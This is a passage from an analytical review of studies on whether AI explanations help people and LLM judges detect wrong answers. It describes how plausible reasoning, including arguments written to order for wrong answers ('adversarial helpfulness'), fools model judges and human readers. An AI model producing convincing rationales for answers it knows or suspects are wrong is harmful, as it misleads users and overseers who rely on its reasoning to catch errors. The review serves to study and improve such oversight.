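The model's overall accuracy on ECQA was 65.9%. If the sample had the same accuracy, about 72% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones had plausible rationales, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. This estimate is rough. On e-SNLI, both figures in the table are above the model's overall accuracy of 87.4%, so at least that sample was not typical.

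A ratio of 1.8 is more encouraging than the REV result, but the annotators probably inflated it somewhat. Some of them, like the raters in *WT5?!*, may have rejected a rationale because they noticed that the answer was wrong. One rationale they accepted argues that Danny missed his flight because he stayed too long on a couch, an object made for people to relax in. The gold label is "bed", which seems no better than "couch".

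*ZARA* also presents an automatic plausibility score that needs no gold labels. The rationale becomes a premise and the answer becomes a hypothesis, and three existing inference models estimate whether the premise implies the hypothesis. On all four datasets, answers with high scores were right more often than randomly chosen ones, and answers with the lowest scores were right least often.

For e-SNLI, however, the inference models also received the original premise, so they were solving the same task as the model they were checking, and their score is largely a second judgment of the answer. Retraining the T5 models on their own high-scoring outputs raised the largest model's accuracy on ECQA from 65.9% to 70.0%, while the smallest model's fell from 41.4% to 39.5%. *ZARA* suggests that the small models forgot some of their common sense. Another possible explanation is that the smallest model,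 which gave many wrong answers, wrote convincing rationales for too many of them and was then trained on those errors.

### Rationales on unfamiliar datasets

Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*. They fine-tuned T5-Large and OLMo-7B, an open language model, to give labels and explanations, then applied them to 19 datasets not used in fine-tuning, covering natural language inference, fact-checking, and finding false statements in summaries. An 11-billion-parameter T5, trained on human judgments, gave each explanation an Acceptability score between 0 and 1.

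When they grouped their best models' outputs by this score, accuracy rose with the score up to about 0.6. However, they computed the score with the gold label instead of the model's predicted label. As with RQ, a good argument for a wrong label therefore scores badly, so some of the link between score and accuracy is built into the method. Needing the gold label also means the score can't be used to detect errors on questions whose answers are unknown.

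Yang and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.48 between the Acceptability score and crowd workers' judgments, but they showed the workers only explanations of correctly predicted labels. These ratings therefore can't show whether the score detects wrong predictions. The researchers could test this properly by recomputing the score with the predicted labels.

### Showing the reasoning to a model judge

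Developers now often use one language model to judge another's answers. If rationales carry useful information, a judge should do better when it can read them. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave judges 500 short factual questions with answers, once without the reasoning behind the answers and once with it. Their results imply the likelihood ratios below, where the evidence is now the judge's acceptance of the answer.

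| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers alone | With its reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers alone | With its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 benefited from seeing the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small model. It accepted 29% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 8% with it, though the share of right answers it rejected rose to 44%. When judges saw the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model, their approval became nearly useless as a sign that an answer was right. GPT-4o accepted 53% of DeepSeek's answers when it saw them alone, and 83% of those were right. When it also saw the reasoning, it accepted 92%, and only 49% of those were right. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks sound even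 when its answer is wrong. Their judges had to answer immediately, and might do better if they could think first.

More recent judges still have this weakness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that can read both images and text. Adding a plausible explanation lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers by about 13 percentage points on average. Judges accepted 36–39% of the answers they had previously labelled "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when an empty text in the same format was added. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when explanations were added.

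Such results may occur partly because judges check whether the reasoning agrees with the answer without checking the reasoning itself. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) used a simple program to edit 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows how often three judges accepted each version.

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
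|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One wrong number in the middle, final answer still right | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer, reasoning unchanged | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong number throughout the reasoning and the answer | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The first two judges accepted a wrong answer more often when the reasoning supported it, although that version contains more errors. R1-distill, the smallest judge, accepted most wrong answers either way. None of the three reacted to the wrong number in the middle. Some of those numbers may not have affected any later line, and a lenient judge could treat them as slips, but neither possibility explains why the first two judges more often accepted the version with more errors.

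### Asking about truth separately

Judges do better when they have the source text and a specific question about the rationale. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) gave a DeepSeek model a question, the evidence, a proposed answer and a rationale. They altered some of the rationales to include a false name, date or other fact. On 100 HotpotQA questions, they asked the model whether the rationale was faithful to the evidence. It rated all the unaltered rationales as faithful, but only 11–12% of the altered ones. It still rated the answer as supported in 84–90% of the altered cases.

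When the model had to give a single verdict, it often rejected right answers because their rationales contained an error. An error in a rationale is a reason to recheck the answer, but people and models can reach right answers through bad arguments. The errors in the altered rationales may also have been easier to catch than natural mistakes. An audit of 100 unaltered rationales, perhaps from other datasets, found real errors in 11.

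In longer reasoning, one false statement can make everything after it look correct. If a judge accepts that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, the step to "he could shoot a free throw" is sound. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that addresses this by evaluating each step using only premises that have already passed the check. The method reached an F1 score of 90.3% on long artificial chains and 72.1% across four benchmarks. F1 falls both when a checker misses errors and when it raises false alarms. These scores are for detecting faulty steps, so they don't show how often the method catches a wrong final answer.

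A checker can also miss what a rationale leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had six models look for errors in reasoning about images, and they found omissions harder to detect than contradictions or invented details. The rationale for "Hohokam" never mentions the professor, but it does contain a false claim that a reader could look up. Many other rationales shaped by a hint could leave out the hint without saying anything false.

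### Asking the question again

Another approach is to compare several rationales. If small changes in wording lead to incompatible answers, at least one answer is wrong, and a reader can tell this without knowing the subject. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) has a model explain a claim twice, first assuming it is true and then assuming it is false. Given the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has reliably learned the correct answer should name Canberra both times, whereas a model with low certainty may write a different explanation to suit each assumption, much as the *NILE* generators wrote an explanation for every label.

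Consistency measures how settled a model's answer is, so it can't expose a mistake the model makes every time. For example, repeating the question about the Argentine salt flat would not have exposed the wrong answer Gemini 2.5 Flash usually gave, but reversing the question did.

Inconsistency can also lead a reader to discard a sound argument. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) gives an example in which a model switched its answer after a negligible change to the question, although its original reasoning still applied. To know how much weight consistency deserves, one would need its likelihood ratio, which is how often right answers stay the same after such changes divided by how often wrong ones do.

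### When checking the rationale saves work

A rationale is easiest to check when the necessary evidence is already on the page. For example, the two birth years are enough to show that "George Atzerodt" is the wrong answer to the question of who was older. A rationale that quotes a long document can also save time, because the reader can search for the quoted sentence instead of reading the whole document.

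A rationale doesn't save work in checking an answer when the evidence is short enough to answer the question directly. Zhang and Wu found that unaltered rationales changed their verifier's accuracy by at most one percentage point compared with no rationale, since the verifier already had the relevant passages. In mathematics, too, substituting a solution into the original equation is often easier than following a page of algebra.

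Sometimes the key premise is no easier to check than the answer. For example, the claim that people normally bathe in hotel rooms only restates the answer "hotel room". As Tu and colleagues point out, a judge that can't tell whether an answer is correct may be even less able to evaluate the reasoning, which requires the same knowledge and has more steps to check.

Longer rationales also take more work to check. One false premise may be enough to make a reader suspicious, but to confirm that a rationale is sound, she has to check every premise and whether the conclusion follows. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that splits reasoning steps into small factual questions and searches the web for evidence on each. It flags a step if the sources conflict or if it finds none, which catches more errors but leaves the user to sort out the false alarms. If the original question is short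 and factual, the reader could search for its answer directly instead.

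## How people respond to a convincing rationale for a wrong answer

A convincing rationale can make a reader accept more answers of every kind, or it can help her tell right answers from wrong ones. A researcher who measures only trust, or only how often people follow the AI, can't distinguish these two effects. Write R for the share of right answers that readers accept, W for the share of wrong answers they accept, and p for the share of the AI's answers that are right. The share of answers that readers judge correctly is

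A = pR + (1 − p)(1 − W).

Suppose an explanation makes readers 10 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. If the AI is right half the time, the share of correct decisions readers make stays the same. If it is right 70% of the time, that share rises by 4 points, even though readers have become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The difference between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones measures that ability.

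### Science problems that readers could not check

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted readers who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. They recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems, and four of those answers were wrong. Everyone saw the same four problems, plus four that the researchers drew at random. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

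The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One saw only the answer, and another also saw the full reasoning R1 had written before answering. A third saw a summary of that reasoning by GPT-4o-mini. The fourth saw an argument by another model, DeepSeek V3, that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw DeepSeek V3's arguments both for and against it.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
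|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures support only "persuasive". The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8. R1's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. If these explanations had only persuaded people, acceptance of right and wrong answers should have risen by similar amounts.

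They also write that two-sided arguments were the only kind of explanation that led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But in their table, the summary also did both, with a smaller effect.

*False trust*, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the others. This conflicts with their third claim, that explanations increased false trust. They suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it. That seems likely, but it means that the explanations gave the other groups some information they could use to judge it.

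Participants who saw R1's full reasoning or a one-sided argument still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They were good at recognising right answers but performed close to chance on wrong ones.

Each of these percentages comes from about 100 judgments, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points, and probably more because some people tend to accept everything. The rises of about 14 points for right answers are roughly twice the standard error. The 3.8-point rise for wrong answers and the 7.3-point fall with two-sided arguments could easily be due to chance.

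Which explanation is best also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Palod and colleagues set this rate at 50%. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates as in the table, they would judge 70.8% of answers correctly with one-sided arguments and 66.2% with two-sided ones. Two-sided arguments do better only when the AI is right less than about 64% of the time, or when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. In practice, people would probably also trust an AI more if it were usually right.

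Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the time for R1's own reasoning. DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided arguments from just the problem and the answer, with no information about how R1 reached that answer. People evidently judged whether an explanation was clear, which is weak evidence that it was faithful.

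Participants accepted 86.7% of R1's answers when they found its reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. The published figures imply that about 45% of the answers with helpful reasoning were wrong, compared with about 56% of the others. Finding the reasoning helpful was therefore a weak sign that an answer was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, but participants treated it as a strong one.

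### Why explanations help with some tasks and not others

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, got a less encouraging result from a larger group. Their 320 participants read short profiles and decided whether a student would pass a course, or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

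People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Participants who saw extremely persuasive explanations did not agree with the AI the most, perhaps because they found the explanations overdone, and they took much longer to decide.

Marusich and colleagues also analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they had some ability to spot errors. Explanations raised agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, which suggests that they weakened this ability. The researchers had not planned this comparison and show it only as a plot, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in agreement. It does fit with the lack of any change in accuracy, because a 5-point rise in agreement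 for both kinds of prediction would improve accuracy by only 2 points, which the study could easily have missed.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that explanations could help people a great deal. They tested 80 university students on ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. In a separate study, 100 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a grid of shapes, again with an AI that was right six times out of ten. Both studies had 20 people in each group.

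The table shows how often participants chose the right answer when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues call the second measure *error recovery*. It is stricter than the measure Palod and colleagues used, because participants had to find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one.

| Task and type of help | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
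|---|---|---|
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT, answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| LSAT, answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT, answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Puzzles, answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Puzzles, answer and AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |

On the LSAT, ChatGPT-5's explanations improved both measures. Students who saw them answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. They were the only group to beat the AI's 60%, but they still answered incorrectly on more than half of the questions the AI got wrong.

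The difference in accuracy was statistically significant. The evidence on error recovery is less clear, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy. Two different measures rarely give identical values, so one is probably a copying mistake. The rise from 27.5% to 47.5% is still fairly large for groups that each made 80 such judgments.

On the puzzles, people given the AI's explanation had the lowest recovery rate of any group with AI help, but the differences between those groups were not significant.

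The results probably differ because some arguments are easier for readers to check than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each statement in the explanation with the text. But a student's profile does not settle whether she passed her course. An explanation can correctly mention her study time and lack of past failures, draw a reasonable conclusion, and still support a wrong prediction, and careful reading would not reveal the error.

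This account fits the visual puzzles less well, because everything needed to solve them is also on the page. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the format matters. An LSAT explanation uses the same words as the question, whereas a reader has to translate a verbal explanation of a puzzle into shapes and positions.

The explanations also differed in what they covered. For the LSAT, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options, while for the puzzles, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain only its chosen option. LSAT readers therefore got some information about the right option even when the AI had chosen another, which could explain much of the improvement in error recovery. ChatGPT-5 is also newer and may have written better explanations.

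Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. A useful experiment would give all participants the same LSAT questions and the same answers from ChatGPT-5, but show half of the participants only the comment on the option the model chose. If that half's recovery rate fell to that of people who saw no explanation, the comments on the other options would be responsible for the gain.

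### Arguments written to order

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, studied what happens when someone asks a language model to explain a given answer to a problem. If the answer is wrong, the explanation may make it look right. They call this *adversarial helpfulness* and found that it affects both people and language models acting as judges. The word "adversarial" is slightly misleading, since nobody has to intend harm. A student who pastes a wrong answer into a chatbot and asks why it is correct could get such an explanation.

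The one-sided arguments in the study of science problems came from a prompt that told DeepSeek V3 to explain why R1's answer was correct, whether or not it was. After a label-first T5 model writes "backache", it similarly has to explain an answer that is already fixed, although it chose that answer itself.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how such arguments affect people on questions they can already answer. They took 50 questions from CommonsenseQA, the source of the housework question, and 50 about social situations from the Social IQA dataset. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against the correct answer, and did the same for one wrong answer. Five people rated every combination on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, and readers can work them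 out from the published changes.

| Answer rated | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |
| Social IQA, correct | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social IQA, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |

Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more likely and correct answers seem less likely. People still rated correct answers higher on average, but the gap shrank from 1.94 points without arguments to 1.05 with them on CommonsenseQA, and from 1.76 to 1.03 on Social IQA.

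Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't normally argue for something obvious, so an argument that an obvious answer is plausible may make readers wonder whether the answer is only plausible. Another possible cause is that a separate group rated the answers without arguments and may have used the scale differently. Such a difference can't explain the whole pattern, because arguments for and against the same wrong answers moved the ratings in opposite directions.

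Opposing arguments had the largest effects, lowering the ratings of correct answers by more than a point. In one question, about where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, the correct answer is "bedroom". GPT-4o's argument against this answer was that people in many households share bedrooms. The objection is weak, but most everyday answers have some exception that a fluent writer can bring up.

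In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people how much they trusted answers to exam-style questions in subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Each person saw 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, all with explanations. The researchers had a Llama model write these explanations after telling it which answer to defend. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on.

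In about 65% of cases, people said they had relied on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not significant. When they relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

Fan and colleagues describe people's trust in right and wrong answers as nearly identical, but that is true only of the cases where people relied on the explanation. Someone who recognises a wrong answer will probably say that she used her own knowledge, which excludes her case from this comparison. Across all cases, people trusted right answers about 0.4 points more.

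The gap in trust between right and wrong answers depended heavily on the difficulty of the question. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They did the same in medicine and business, but in mathematics trust averaged 3.95 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. These figures may overstate how convincing ordinary explanations are, because the researchers removed the explanations that an automatic judge rated least trustworthy. They also asked people only to report their trust, not to act on the answers.

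In both of these studies, the researchers chose the wrong answers and asked a model to argue for them. The results show that language models can write convincing arguments for wrong answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that people find models' explanations of their own wrong predictions persuasive, but neither study had a model explain its own mistake.

The science problems and LSAT questions are closer to that situation because the models' wrong answers were real mistakes. Palod and colleagues showed people the reasoning R1 wrote before its mistakes, and this did not make them accept more of its wrong answers. ChatGPT-5's explanations of its LSAT answers made students more likely to recover from its errors. The text that accompanies real mistakes may therefore be less convincing than arguments written on request for wrong answers, though two small studies with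 different tasks can't establish this.

### Remedies tested on readers

Showing arguments on both sides had opposite effects in two of the studies. On the science problems, it increased the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers from 6.2 to 20.8 points. On the common-sense questions, it reduced the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers from 1.94 to 1.46 on CommonsenseQA and from 1.76 to 0.97 on Social IQA, mainly because ratings of right answers fell.

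The difference may come from how much readers already know. Almost any relevant information can help someone who can't solve a chemistry problem, because they would otherwise be close to guessing. Someone who already knows where people listen to the radio has little to gain from the arguments and may start to doubt a correct belief.

The science study has some evidence for this, because participants first said how familiar each problem was. The table shows how often they judged the AI's answer correctly.

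| What participants said about the problem | Answer only | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| They might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 64.0% |
| They knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 61.5% |

The last row is very uncertain, since the 61.5% could come from as few as 13 judgments. R1's full reasoning, at 58.9%, did slightly better than two-sided arguments for people who could not solve the problem. For now, two-sided arguments seem worth trying when readers can't judge the answer themselves, but there is no good reason to add them to questions people find easy.

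Another common suggestion is for people to answer the question themselves before seeing the AI's view. Cohen and colleagues had 27 students do this on visual puzzles. The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence stayed level when they saw the answer but rose slightly after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

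We can't tell from these figures whether answering first helped, because every student did so. When students disagreed with the AI, 81.8% of the least confident switched to its answer, compared with 35.9% of the most confident. This suggests that committing to an answer first might make people more likely to reject the AI's answer, whether it is wrong or right.

Showing probabilities instead of an explanation raised error recovery on the LSAT by 7.5 percentage points but lowered agreement with right answers by the same amount. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so the probabilities were a poor warning of errors. For the puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of taking the AI's answer whenever its two most probable options were more than 10 percentage points apart, and otherwise keeping the person's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to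 69.5%, but error recovery would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. The calculation reused existing answers, and nobody has tried the system on new participants.

Sources may help too. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. This makes sense if the main problem is that readers can't check what they are told. Fan and colleagues similarly propose that a system should look up every citation and number in an explanation and mark those it can't verify, but they have not tested this.

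Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that models present arguments and leave the decision to a person. A medical system might list the evidence for and against several diagnoses without recommending one. They have not tested this either. Among these experiments, the LSAT study comes closest. Its explanations covered every option, and students recovered from more of the AI's errors. But those students also saw which answer the AI had chosen, and they might have done better or worse without seeing it.
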